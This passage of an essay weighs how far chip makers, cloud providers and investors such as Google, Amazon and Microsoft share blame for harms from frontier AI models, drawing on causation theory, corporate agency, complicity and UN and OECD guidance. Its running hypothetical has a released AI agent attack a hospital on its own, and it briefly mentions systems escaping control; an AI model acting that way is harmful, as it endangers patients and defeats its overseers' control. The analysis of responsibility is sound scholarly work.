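When the companies are separate, other people make five decisions after the vendor has designed its chip, but not all of them break the causal chain. The cloud company chooses freely to rent out its servers, but it has not seen the tests, so its choice is poorly informed. The user does not know that the agent might attack a hospital. The lab has seen the tests and releases the model anyway, so its decision is the clearest intervening act.

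A lawyer might object that the lab did not break the chain either, because it never intended to harm the hospital and may only have been careless. It would be odd, though, if a reckless lab shielded the chip vendor from responsibility and a careless one did not. The objection matters less if the vendor's critics are complaining about the risk rather than the deaths. The lab knew that releasing the model would endanger other people and released it anyway, so it created the risk deliberately even though it did not intend the deaths.

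If the model is Gemini, the decision to release it is just as free and informed, but Google is the one making it. People can't distance themselves from a harm by pointing to their own later choices. If a man buys a gun and shoots his neighbour a year later, his decision to shoot doesn't separate the purchase from the harm.

If a man buys a gun for hunting and later uses it in a crime, the crime does not make the purchase wrong. Similarly, Google's early TPU designers were working on voice recognition and translation, and nothing Gemini does can make that work blameworthy in retrospect. But Google can't answer its critics as a chip vendor can, by admitting that its chips helped and adding that a separate lab decided to take the risk. Google has to defend that decision because it made the decision itself.

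The difference is much smaller if a gang tells the agent to attack the hospital and then demands a ransom. The gang acts freely, knows what it is doing and intends the harm, so on Hart and Honoré's view its act breaks the causal chain for the vendor, the lab and Google alike. Integration therefore shortens the path from chip design to harm more in accidents, and in cases where a system escapes control, than in deliberate misuse.

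Amazon's position is less clear when Anthropic trains Claude on Trainium chips. Anthropic decides what to train, so its choice comes between Amazon's chips and any harm. For that choice to reduce Amazon's responsibility, Anthropic needs a motive of its own, yet part of Amazon's financing arrives only as Anthropic reaches milestones in computing capacity. Anthropic would probably want more computing power anyway, and a capacity milestone is not a reason to release a dangerous model. Its choice therefore seems independent enough to reduce Amazon's responsibility, though it would be much less independent if Amazon paid on the release of a particular model.

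### Chips built for one model

Causal distance depends on specificity as well as free choices, and chip designers have been moving steadily away from general-purpose products. As SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (2026) explains, an AI start-up that buys a graphics card may also be paying for image-drawing circuits that it doesn't use. A company that designs its own chips can leave such circuits out. Google has gone further and split its latest TPUs into the 8t, for training models, and the 8i, for running them. Outside customers can also rent TPUs, so these chips still have many uses.

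Google's model developers also contribute to its chips. Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, reported in 2025 that its Gemini-based coding agent, AlphaEvolve, had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit. Google's engineers put the change into a forthcoming TPU. A chip designer in this position can hardly regard the model as an unknown customer's responsibility.

In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Google was developing a chip, informally called Frozen v2, with part of Gemini built into the circuits. *Google Frozen chip* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the chip would fix Gemini's architecture, the structure of its neural network, but Google could still load new weights. Google was reportedly still deciding how much of the model to build in, and had not confirmed the project. It hoped to use the chip alongside its TPUs from 2028.

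The attraction is efficiency, because ordinary chips use time and power moving a model's data in and out of memory. SiliconANGLE suggests that Google could put enough memory on Frozen v2 to hold all of Gemini, and that it might combine several calculations into one. Frozen v2 would reportedly produce six to ten times as much output as Google's current chips for the same power.

An ordinary TPU could forecast the weather instead of running Gemini. Frozen v2 would have almost no use except running Gemini or another model with the same structure, so its designers could not claim ignorance of its purpose. But people use Gemini for homework, translation and computer code, and nearly everything Frozen v2 did would be harmless. The chip's specificity would connect its designers to whatever risks Gemini carries, but would not make those risks worse.

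The chip would also run finished models rather than train them. It would therefore have little effect on dangers that arise during training and much more on dangers that grow with use. If Google could run up to ten times as many copies of an agent on the same electricity, a rare failure would happen more often.

According to *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* (James, 2026), an earlier version of the project would have fixed the model's weights in the chip as well as its architecture. This would have brought chip design even closer to release, because approving the chip would have meant committing to one finished model, including its flaws. If Google had then discovered that the model would help people make weapons, it could not have loaded a safer version onto chips it had already made. It would have had to add safeguards around the model, switch the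 chips off or replace them. With replaceable weights, a company can decide which model to release separately from deciding to make the chip.

A company can make highly specific chips without training models, though. Zafar (2026), in *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon*, reports that the bank Morgan Stanley expects early production of the chip in 2027, and that the chip company Marvell is a possible partner. Marvell would be an outside supplier working on a single-purpose product. Broadcom is already in a similar position with the chip it is developing for OpenAI. Integration makes this kind of design easier, because engineers need to know a model's structure years in advance and a lab will share it more readily with colleagues than with a supplier. But the fit between chip and model is what matters morally, whoever employs the engineers.

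### The accountability horizon

Knowledge is the remaining component of causal distance, and separate companies often have little of it. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh explain that a company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers but loses sight of the chain a step or two further on. They call this limit the accountability horizon. For example, Nvidia knows which cloud company bought its chips, but it may not know which lab is using them this week, let alone what the lab's safety tests found.

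Engineers can also take a narrow view of what they should look into, like the developers who thought their work was too general-purpose to need ethical scrutiny. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023) and connected this attitude with modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts that other people can use without looking inside. Modularity is good engineering, but it encourages each engineer to leave possible harms to the previous or next person in the chain.

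Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that we can coherently hold an organisation accountable for a risk only if it knows about the risk and has control over it at the same time. In the hospital case, the cloud company could have refused to supply servers but did not know about the failed tests. The chip vendor did not know about them either, and it had no control once it had sold the chips. Google has both knowledge and control, because it has the test results, the servers and the authority to stop the release.

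Integration thus removes commercial secrecy as an obstacle. Google's cloud staff don't need another company's permission to see Gemini's test results, though their own managers may still restrict access. Some dangers still appear only when people use a system, and Google can predict its users' behaviour little better than any other developer can. Google Cloud also has to respect its customers' confidentiality, so it may know no more about a rival's training run than any other cloud provider hosting it would.

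People within a single company can also fail to share information. In 2006 an engineer at General Motors approved a stronger ignition switch but left the part number unchanged. Colleagues investigating crashes in older cars could not work out why the newer ones were safer. The company did not recall the older cars until 2014, although it had the information it needed for years, in the sense that its employees had it between them.

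Widder and Nafus's findings suggest that something similar could happen at Google, since modularity shapes how engineers work even within one company. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) likewise trace diffused responsibility to work divided among teams as well as among organisations. They describe a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

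Google would still have a weaker excuse than Nvidia for not knowing, because it could find out more easily. Nvidia can ask a lab for its test results, but the lab can refuse. At Google, senior managers can order one department to share its results with another. If they never ask, or design their reporting so that bad news doesn't reach them, Google is responsible for not knowing.

### Whether Google is one agent

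The argument so far depends on treating Google as one agent that designs a TPU and later releases Gemini. If the chip designers and the employees who release Gemini are instead separate agents who share an employer, the release may be an intervening act, just as it would be if a lab released a model trained on Nvidia's chips.

Google can have employees with conflicting interests and still be a single agent, just as a person can have conflicting aims. Its senior management settles those conflicts and commits the whole company. Milwaukee Sun's *Google plans custom chip to run Gemini models faster* reports that a shortage of computing power has caused internal tensions and led the cloud division to turn away some potential deals. Google's chief executive told investors that Gemini's needs come first.

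Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies can have intentions because each has a chart that shows who reports to whom, and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's rather than an employee's own. The executives who approve a new model may be thinking about a bonus or a promotion. But if they approve it through the proper procedure and in line with company policy, the company has its own reason for releasing the model, such as winning customers from a competitor.

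Christian List and Philip Pettit made a more formal case in *Group Agency* (2011), starting from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three executives must decide whether to delay a model. Company policy is to delay it if and only if it can break into hospital systems and its safeguards are too weak to prevent this.

| | Can it break in? | Are the safeguards too weak? | Delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
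| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the executives think the model can break in, and most think the safeguards are too weak. The company's policy requires a delay if both are true, yet most of them vote against one. Each executive is consistent, but if the company adopts the majority view on every question, it contradicts itself.

One solution is to vote only on the two factual questions and apply the policy to the results. The company then delays the model, although two of its three executives think it should not. List and Pettit argued that any group that wants to keep its judgments consistent must sometimes take positions that most of its members reject. They concluded from this that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. Such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand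 the considerations on each side, and has enough control to act on its judgment.

The same example shows why they thought we need to hold groups responsible. Suppose the executives vote only on whether to delay, and decide by two votes to one to release the model. Ben honestly trusted the safeguards, and Carla honestly doubted that the model could break in. Each may have made a reasonable mistake. If we can blame only individuals, perhaps no one is to blame for the release, even though the company's own policy, applied to the majority's beliefs, would have stopped it.

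Manuel Velasquez rejected corporate responsibility in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). He argued that people are responsible for an act only if they formed the intention and carried it out with their own bodies. A company has no body, so employees perform every act we attribute to it. Velasquez also worried that blaming companies lets guilty employees escape blame and makes innocent ones suffer. David Rönnegard developed the argument in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015). A moral agent must be able to form intentions and choose freely, and in his view a company can do neither, because its members do all the intending and choosing.

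Velasquez and Rönnegard have a fair answer to the voting puzzle. The three executives cast the votes, and they or their colleagues adopted the rule for combining them, so the company's decision follows entirely from what people did. List and Pettit show that we can't predict the decision by asking what most executives think about a delay, but that doesn't show that the company has a mind.

On the other hand, Velasquez's view fits badly with cases like the ignition switch, where no employee put together what the company's staff knew between them. We can criticise each person for a small lapse, but the lapses don't add up to the charge people want to make, that General Motors sold dangerous cars for years when it was in a position to know better. This charge can make sense against a company without a mind if the company has a structure for gathering information, comparing options and changing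 course when someone objects, and Google has one.

Integration would matter even if Velasquez were right that a company like Google is not itself an agent. The same few executives have authority over Google's chips, its cloud and the release of Gemini, while nobody has that authority over both Nvidia and OpenAI. The path from chip to harm is therefore shorter for Google's executives than for Nvidia's, because people they cannot overrule make fewer of the decisions along the way.

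### The problem of many hands

Integration less obviously shortens the path for anyone below them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Blaming whoever is in charge lets subordinates off, and may condemn a leader for something that leader could not have prevented. Blaming everybody in the organisation ignores how much their contributions differ. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

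An engineer who designs the memory system of a TPU and one who does the same job at Nvidia both finish their work long before anyone trains a model that causes harm. Neither has a vote on the model's release or has seen its test results. If they swapped jobs, neither would become noticeably more or less responsible for what models do. Google may be closer to Gemini's harms than Nvidia is to those of its customers' models, but working for Google does not by itself bring an engineer closer to them.

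Two things could bring her closer. She might work on a chip like Frozen v2 and so know which model it was for. She also has a better chance of being heard. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract under which Google's AI helped the American military analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. She can complain to the company that decides what to train, whereas an Nvidia engineer can protest about whom Nvidia sells to but has little influence over what a customer trains. If she learns that Gemini is dangerous and keeps quiet, she passes up an opportunity that the Nvidia engineer didn't have.

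The problem of many hands therefore remains after integration, but within one company instead of across several. The public can name the company that made the decisions, which helps anyone seeking an explanation. Finding the people who should have acted differently may be as hard as before, and perhaps harder, because separate companies at least leave contracts and invoices that show who did what for whom.

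### Suppliers and users who remain outside

Google still depends on outside suppliers such as TSMC, ASML and Broadcom. On Hart and Honoré's view, Google's decision to train and release a model separates these suppliers from the harms the model causes, just as a lab's decision separates Nvidia. A chip like Frozen v2 would weaken the suppliers' claim to have made a general-purpose part, but they still would not know from it what Google's safety tests had found. ASML is even further removed from those harms. Cen and colleagues note that a supplier's behaviour affects everyone downstream of it, and ASML's machines are used to make the chips for almost every frontier model. This gives ASML enormous power over the whole industry, but it cannot target one dangerous training run by withholding a machine.

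Gemini's users, including businesses that connect it to their own software and data, are at the other end of the path. If a hospital gives an agent control of its equipment against Google's explicit warnings, the hospital has made a free and informed choice. That choice distances Google from any resulting harm, as it would any other developer.

The gang that attacks the hospital is also outside Google, and its deliberate crime would seem to break the chain, although courts have long made an exception for people whose job included preventing the crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. England's Court of Appeal made the decorator pay, even though the thief had acted freely, because the decorator had a duty to take reasonable care to keep thieves out. Honoré writes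 in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that providing others with opportunities to do harm can ground responsibility, even if we would not naturally say that the provider caused the harm.

A developer that expects criminals to try its model, and can train it to refuse them, is in much the same position as the decorator. Google would share responsibility for the gang's attack if it had left out reasonable safeguards. A lab that trained its model on rented servers would too, because the duty comes from releasing the model rather than from owning the chips.

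Google also publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so anyone can download them and run them on Nvidia chips in another company's data centre. Google then controls neither the hardware nor the cloud, and it cannot take the model back. If someone uses a downloaded model to cause harm, Google is as far removed from that harm as any other lab that publishes its weights.

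## The claim to be only a supplier, and what remains of it

A company that says it only supplied an input may mean any of four things: that the customer chose how to use it, that the input has many uses, that the supplier could not have known of the danger, or that it had no say in what the customer did. One claim can be true while another is false. The shop that sells a knife to a man who has just named his victim can point to the man's own choice, but it can't plead ignorance. Google, Amazon and Microsoft may likewise lose part of the intermediary excuse and keep the rest. (A supplier may add that someone else would have sold the same thing, but that concerns how much difference it made.)

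### Four claims in one excuse

Google trains and releases Gemini itself, so the only customers it can point to are the people and businesses that use the finished model. Anthropic, by contrast, chooses what to train on the TPUs it rents from Google and the Trainium chips it rents from Amazon. But Google and Amazon also sell Claude through their clouds, and they can't say that someone else decided to offer it there. Microsoft can say that OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, but Microsoft itself chose to release the products it builds on OpenAI's models.

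The claim that the product has many uses is true of TPUs, which trading firms and universities also rent. But a supplier can sometimes infer a buyer's purpose from the size of an order. Hardly anyone needs as much computing as Anthropic has ordered from Google, except to train and run frontier models. Google can't tell from the order whether a future Claude will be dangerous, but it can't claim to have thought the chips were for something other than frontier models.

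Generality is a poorer excuse for companies that train models. People use Gemini and Claude mostly for harmless things, but critics of frontier AI worry partly about this generality, since a model that is good at all kinds of programming will also be good at breaking into computers. A developer can also train a model to refuse some requests, which a chip designer can't do with a chip.

Google has Gemini's test results, so it can plead ignorance only of dangers that reasonable testing would have missed. It knows less about Claude, but more than a cloud provider that trains no models would. Because Google trains frontier models itself, it knows which dangerous abilities tend to appear in them and how to test for them, which weakens its excuse even for models it doesn't train. Amazon, which trains Nova, has some of the same expertise.

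Much of what the cloud companies learn about Claude in particular may not help them judge its dangers. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of the clouds' "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Amazon can't tell from what Anthropic charges a bank whether Claude can help design a virus. But a large investor can also ask about safety tests, and if it takes care to learn the prices and never asks about the tests, it is choosing not to know. Microsoft has less excuse than Amazon or Google for not knowing what the models can do, because its licence gives it the weights of OpenAI's models and it can test them itself.

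The suppliers' remaining claim is that they had no say. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, and Microsoft can't order OpenAI to stop a training run, but these limits concern only the labs' decisions. Amazon itself chose to put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and Google chose to put in about $33 billion, including $10 billion at the time of the public share sale. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own or other customers' computing needs ahead of Anthropic's. If they can do that for commercial reasons, it is hard to believe that they could do nothing for safety reasons.

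This doesn't mean Amazon should have demanded a vote, because its vote might have pushed Anthropic towards worse decisions. Amazon earns more when Claude sells more, and it also sells a rival model. An investor accused of giving up control on purpose has a reasonable defence if it accepted non-voting shares to keep the lab independent. The defence would be stronger if the investor had secured something short of a vote, such as a right to see safety tests. The published contracts are too heavily redacted to show whether Amazon or Google did so.

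| Claim | Google, for Gemini | Google, as supplier of TPUs to Anthropic | Amazon, for Claude | Microsoft, for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer chose the use | Only against users | Yes | Yes for training; no for selling Claude | Yes for OpenAI's products; no for its own |
| The input is general-purpose | Weak | True of the chips, less so of the order | True of the chips, weak for the model it sells | True of the servers, weak for the models |
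| The supplier could not know | No, except for dangers that testing would miss | Partly; it knows the field and could ask | Partly, for the same reasons | Hardly; it has the weights |
| The supplier had no say | No | Yes over training; no over supply | Yes over training; no over investing, supplying and selling | Yes over training; no over its own products |

### Complicity as contribution

Even where the excuse holds, it shows only that the lab made the decision, and people can share responsibility for other people's decisions. Philosophers call this complicity, meaning responsibility for contributing to a wrong whose principal author is someone else. Google isn't complicit in what it does with Gemini, because it is the principal author itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could be complicit in what a partner lab does, but only if the lab does something wrong. Someone who thinks training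 any frontier model is wrong will therefore find complicity throughout the industry, while someone who objects only to reckless releases will find it only among companies that contributed to one. Suppose, then, that a partner lab, like the lab in the hospital example, released a model even though its tests had gone badly.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a fairly low bar for complicity. The helper must contribute voluntarily and must know, or be at fault for not knowing, that the act contributes and that what it contributes to is wrong. The helper need not want the wrong to happen.

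Above that minimum, complicity is a matter of degree. For Lepora and Goodin, blame depends on how bad the main wrong is (*B*), how far the helper was responsible for its own act (*R*), how much it contributed (*C*) and how far it shared the wrongdoer's purpose (*S*). *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

Suppose that the reckless release scores 10 for badness and that a chip supplier made a tenth of the greatest possible contribution, so *C* is 0.1. The supplier had heard rumours about the tests but hadn't seen the results, so *R* is 0.5, and it didn't share the lab's purpose, so *S* is 0. Its blame is 0.5 × 10 × 0.1, or 0.5. If someone sends the supplier the results and it carries on as before, *R* rises to 1 and its blame doubles, even though it supplies the same chips.

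Nobody can measure these quantities. The second half of the formula also leaves out badness, so sharing a petty thief's purpose oddly adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's. But the structure is useful. Responsibility multiplies everything else, so a supplier that knew nothing and had no reason to investigate is not to blame at all. A supplier that never wanted any harm can still be to blame, because shared purpose is only added to the total.

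The size of a contribution depends on how central it was, how close it was to the harm, whether the helper could undo it, when it came, whether the helper took part in the planning, and how readily the helper went along with the plan. Goodin and Lepora (2017) also mention how often the helper contributed. Not all of these factors count against an investor that also supplies chips and sells the finished model but has no vote, which is roughly Amazon's position with Anthropic.

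Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong would not have happened without it in any similar situation. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin makes an essential contribution. A back-up assassin makes a potentially essential one, because he is needed only if the first assassin fails. Amazon's supply of chips is probably also a potentially essential contribution, since Anthropic could have trained the model on other companies' chips, though more slowly.

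Amazon is much closer to the harm as a seller than as a chip designer. Training comes early in the causal chain, while selling access to Claude comes just before the customer uses it. Selling is also the easiest contribution to stop, because Amazon can remove a finished model from its cloud but can't take back the computing that went into it. If Amazon learns of a serious danger and keeps selling the model, it contributes again with each new customer.

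Amazon's lack of a vote helps it here, because Anthropic makes the plans and Amazon at most goes along with them. It is harder to judge how far Amazon shares the lab's purpose. A lab that released a model too early would presumably do so to win customers, not to cause harm, and Amazon also wants Claude to have customers. In the first nine months of 2026 it booked $62.9 billion in gains on private investments, mostly from its Anthropic shares. But it also hopes to sell its own Nova models to some of those customers. On Lepora and Goodin's account, Amazon would be a contributor with a moderate share of the blame if it knew about the tests or should have asked, more than a chip vendor with no reason to suspect anything and much less than the lab.

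Partners who adopt a wrongful plan as their own and carry out part of it are more than complicit. Lepora and Goodin call them co-principals and hold each responsible for the whole wrong, just as each partner in a business is liable for all its debts. A getaway driver is a co-principal in a bank robbery. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime that wants to track innocent people are also co-principals, whereas a researcher who only improves facial recognition is a contributor. An Amazon engineer who adapted a chip to Claude would resemble the consultants in customising the product, but the consultants know that the regime plans persecution. Microsoft would come closer to being a co-principal if it saw the bad test results and agreed with OpenAI to launch the model in both companies' products anyway, because it would then have joined in the reckless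 release.

Some companies much further upstream now also finance a lab. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC joined Google in a $26 billion private purchase of Anthropic's shares at the time of its public offering. That money went to Anthropic, so these companies contribute funding in addition to the chips, memory and manufacturing they sell. Someone who buys Anthropic shares from another investor on the stock exchange gives the company nothing directly, and profiting from a wrong is different from contributing to it.

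### Complicity as taking part

Some philosophers base complicity on intentional participation rather than causal contribution. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* treats these as the two main kinds of account. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz defended the participation account in *Complicity* (2000), using the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that one crew more or less made no noticeable difference to the firestorm. If responsibility depended on making a difference, each airman could say that he had done almost nothing, and nobody would be responsible for the destruction of the city. Kutz held every airman accountable for what they did together, because each intended to take part.

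On Kutz's view, Amazon's responsibility depends on whether it intended to do its part in a project it shared with Anthropic. Having no vote at Anthropic is little excuse, since the airmen didn't vote on the target either, and it doesn't help that Anthropic could have found other chips. An ordinary seller and buyer can cooperate without sharing a project, because they only have to agree on a price. But Amazon finances the lab's growth, supplies its chips, sells its models and stands to gain from its success. Building and selling Claude therefore looks very much like a shared project, even though Amazon has a competing project of its own.

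But most people don't think building and selling Claude is wrong in itself. The wrong in the example was releasing one model after bad test results, which Amazon might never have heard about. If Kutz's account holds a partner responsible for everything done in a shared project, it condemns Amazon for decisions Amazon knew nothing about. But holding partners responsible only for what they knowingly joined would let Amazon escape blame by not asking questions. It seems fairer to hold a partner responsible for the risks it could see were part of the project. Any large investor in a frontier lab can see that the lab will have to judge whether its models are safe while competitors are releasing theirs.

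The contribution and participation accounts disagree most about small enthusiasts and large, indifferent suppliers. A charity that gives a lab a token sum because it believes in the lab's mission participates but contributes very little. A chipmaker that sells a lab most of its hardware, and cares only about payment, contributes a great deal without participating. Amazon and Google are large contributors and willing partners, so the choice of theory matters less for them. On either account, they would share responsibility for a reckless release by Anthropic if they knew of the danger or should have found out, and having no vote would not be enough to excuse them.

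Neither account deals easily with a partner that sees the bad test results and keeps quiet. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* points out that silence is hard to describe as either contributing or taking part. Lepora and Goodin's account can include silence when it encourages the wrongdoer. A lab may delay a release because it expects its largest investors to object, and it loses that reason once it learns that they never do.

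### Causing, contributing and being linked

Theories of complicity are more useful for grading blame than for deciding what a company should do. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, adopted in 2011, are more practical. They are a standard of conduct rather than a law, and they apply to risks as well as to harms that have already happened. They distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm.

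| Relation | What it means | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities bring about the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and help to remedy it |
| Contributing | The company brings about the harm together with others, or helps or encourages someone else to do so | Stop its own contribution, use its leverage over the others, and help to remedy the harm |
| Directly linked | A business partner brings about a harm connected with the company's products, services or operations, but the company has not contributed | Use its leverage or try to gain some, and consider ending the relationship if that fails; it need not provide a remedy |

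Leverage here means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. The difference between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters a good deal to victims, because a company that is only linked to the harm doesn't have to help put it right.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applied this scheme to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), which is also voluntary. The guidance covers chipmakers, cloud providers and investors as well as developers, and recognises that a developer may also design its own hardware. UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) likewise assigns responsibility to every company in the technology value chain, including supply chain actors and distributors. A hyperscaler can dispute only which of the three relations it has, and can't use its place in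 the chain to claim that the scheme doesn't apply to it.

Google would usually be causing or contributing to harm that involves Gemini. If Google releases an agent despite bad test results and the agent attacks a hospital on its own, Google causes the harm. If a gang orders the attack and Google's safeguards were poor, Google contributes to it. Google's cloud division can't claim to be merely linked to Gemini, because a link has to run through a separate business partner. A separate cloud supplier would have a duty to use its leverage to persuade Gemini's developers to stop the harm, but Google has a duty to stop it because it can give those developers orders.

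The line between contributing to harm and being linked to it is harder to draw for a cloud company that supplies somebody else. The OECD says that a contribution must be substantial, and that it includes helping someone else cause harm or giving them an incentive to do so. In its example, a company sells software that monitors workers, including for signs that they are unhappy with their employer. The company contributes to union-busting if it builds in too few safeguards and sells the software to a business with a record of such conduct. It doesn't contribute if it provides the same software to a university for a study of productivity and the university secretly uses it on its own staff, because the company could not have foreseen that harm.

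By that standard, supplying many chips doesn't make Google or Amazon a contributor to everything Anthropic does. If a lab with a careful record hides a bad test result, its cloud provider is only linked to the harm. But a provider that knows the lab keeps releasing dangerous models and still supplies the servers contributes to it. A company that is only linked to a harm can also become a contributor over time. In another OECD example, a developer buys training images from a supplier whose workers suffer mental harm from labelling them. The developer is linked to that harm at first, but may become a contributor if it keeps buying and does nothing.

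The word "incentive" could cover some of the financing, especially the money that Google can withhold if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A lab can raise its revenue by releasing a model early, so a revenue target comes closer to rewarding haste than Amazon's capacity milestones do. Whether the target counts as a substantial contribution depends on how demanding it is and how much money is at stake.

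Amazon and Google also do more than supply an input when they run Claude for their own cloud customers. The OECD classes deploying a system and operating it for customers as activities of companies involved in the AI itself, not of suppliers. If either company knew that a version of Claude was unsafe and kept it available, it would be contributing to any resulting harm and should help the victims.

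Microsoft's connection to a harm caused by an OpenAI model depends on whose product uses the model. If ChatGPT causes harm while running on Azure, Microsoft is probably only linked to the harm as an investor and cloud provider. If a Microsoft product using the same model does the same harm, Microsoft causes or contributes to it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights states in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that businesses are responsible for respecting human rights even when they use AI systems that others developed. The group was writing mainly about companies that don't develop AI, but Microsoft, which does, can hardly have a weaker duty.

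Even for companies that are only linked to a harm, the OECD suggests writing expectations into contracts, making future orders depend on good conduct and, as a stronger measure, restricting services that an AI system needs, such as servers. Investors can ask for safety information, vote against directors or sell their shares. Amazon and Google can't vote against Anthropic's directors, but they own many of the servers that Claude runs on, which gives them more leverage than most shareholders have. In a 2025 report summarised by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the UN human rights office also urged investors to favour companies that respect human rights when developing and using AI.

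Ending a relationship is a last resort in both schemes. The OECD accepts that leaving may be impossible where only a handful of companies make the chips or the general-purpose models. This concession helps a small business that depends on one of those models more than it helps Amazon. The United Nations calls a relationship crucial if it provides something essential that has no reasonable alternative, and Amazon already has its own models and other labs to sell computing to. Without Anthropic, Amazon would lose a lot of money and might breach a contract, but it could stay in business.

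Critics find the OECD's guidance too weak. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls it useful but says it fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. The Manushya Foundation objects that it lets large technology companies talk about responsible AI while their subcontractors' workers file labour complaints in Kenya. That objection concerns working conditions rather than catastrophic risk, but a hyperscaler could similarly praise safety in public while leaving the risky decisions to a partner lab.

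But at least two of the three companies have accepted the UN principles behind the three relations. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance of artificial intelligence*, Google bases its human rights policy on them, and Microsoft commissioned an assessment of its cloud and AI technologies that used them. Neither company can easily dismiss the three relations as a standard imposed by outsiders.

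### Taking the credit

Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, argued at a conference in December 2025 that a company can do AI well only if it owns every layer of the technology, from the energy supply and chips to the models and the software built on them. He said Google was the only company that offered all of these layers (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Google Cloud chief reveals the long game*).

A critic can turn this sales pitch into an argument about blame. If owning the chips and the cloud helps Google make Gemini good, then the chips and cloud help make Gemini what it is, and they would have done so just as much if Gemini had turned out to be dangerous. A company therefore contradicts itself if it claims this contribution when selling to customers but denies it to people the model has harmed.

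The obvious reply is that sales language doesn't prove control. Kurian was trying to sell Google's services to businesses, and executives exaggerate. Google depends on TSMC's factories and rents some of its computing from SpaceX, so it doesn't own every layer in the sense of controlling it. If a small chip company advertised itself as the power behind the AI revolution, nobody would hold it responsible for AI accidents. Blame also requires more than credit does. Google's engineers deserve credit for an efficient chip whatever people do with it, but they deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and failed in some duty.

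Kurian's remark about owning every layer undermines Google's claim to be a general supplier in the case of Gemini. But he also said that Google's system was not closed, since customers could use TPUs or Nvidia chips and choose Gemini or other companies' models. That supports the claim when a customer trains something on a TPU.

The reply is right about control, but the case against Google doesn't depend on Kurian's speech for that point. Google's ownership and management already show that it decides what happens to Gemini. The speech is better evidence of what Google knew and intended. Kurian said that Google had worked on TPUs since 2014 and had expected energy to become a bottleneck alongside chips. After describing ten years of preparation for AI, Google can't plausibly present its chips as a neutral product that happened to be used for a frontier model.

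The same reasoning applies to Amazon and Microsoft if they advertise a partner lab's models as a strength of their own clouds. Advertising Claude would make it harder for Amazon to claim that the model was merely a cloud customer's concern, although it wouldn't give Amazon a say in what Anthropic trains.

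## Experiments on blame and delegation

Amazon and Microsoft can truthfully say that a partner lab makes the riskiest decisions about its models. Philosophers disagree about how good an excuse that is. Psychologists and economists have tested how readily other people accept it, and whether people behave worse when they can leave the harmful step to someone else. Most of these experiments use short stories about companies or have people play games for small sums of money, and don't involve AI.

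### Selling the drug instead of raising its price

*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) starts from Merck's 2005 sale of the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller drug company, Ovation. Ovation raised the price, and some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. Merck continued to manufacture the drugs.

In the first experiment, 150 people read about a company that sold a cancer pill for $3. One group read that the company raised the price to $9. Another read that it sold the drug to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. Both groups rated how unethical the first company was, from 1 to 10. The average was 6.85 when it raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the drug, even though patients paid more after the sale. A third group read both stories and judged the sale worse. Stories about contaminated building land and a polluting power station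 produced the same reversal.

People may judge a seller leniently because they assume it didn't know what the buyer would do, or couldn't control it. Another experiment with 518 Kentucky residents tested this by fixing the final price at $9 in every version. Each resident read only one version, while a separate group of 43 people read all four.

| How the price reached $9 | Rating from people who read one version | Rating from people who read all four |
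|---|---|---|
| The company raised it | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| The company sold the drug and the buyer raised it | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| The same, but the company knew the buyer would raise it | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| The company paid another firm to sell the pill at $9 under that firm's name | 6.62 | 5.76 |

The two columns come from different groups of people, so only comparisons within a column are very informative. In the last version, the first company controlled everything and kept the profit, yet people who read only that version still judged it less harshly than a company that raised the price openly. People who read all four versions judged the three knowing companies almost alike and were more lenient only toward the seller that might not have known, which is close to what Lepora and Goodin recommend in their account of complicity.

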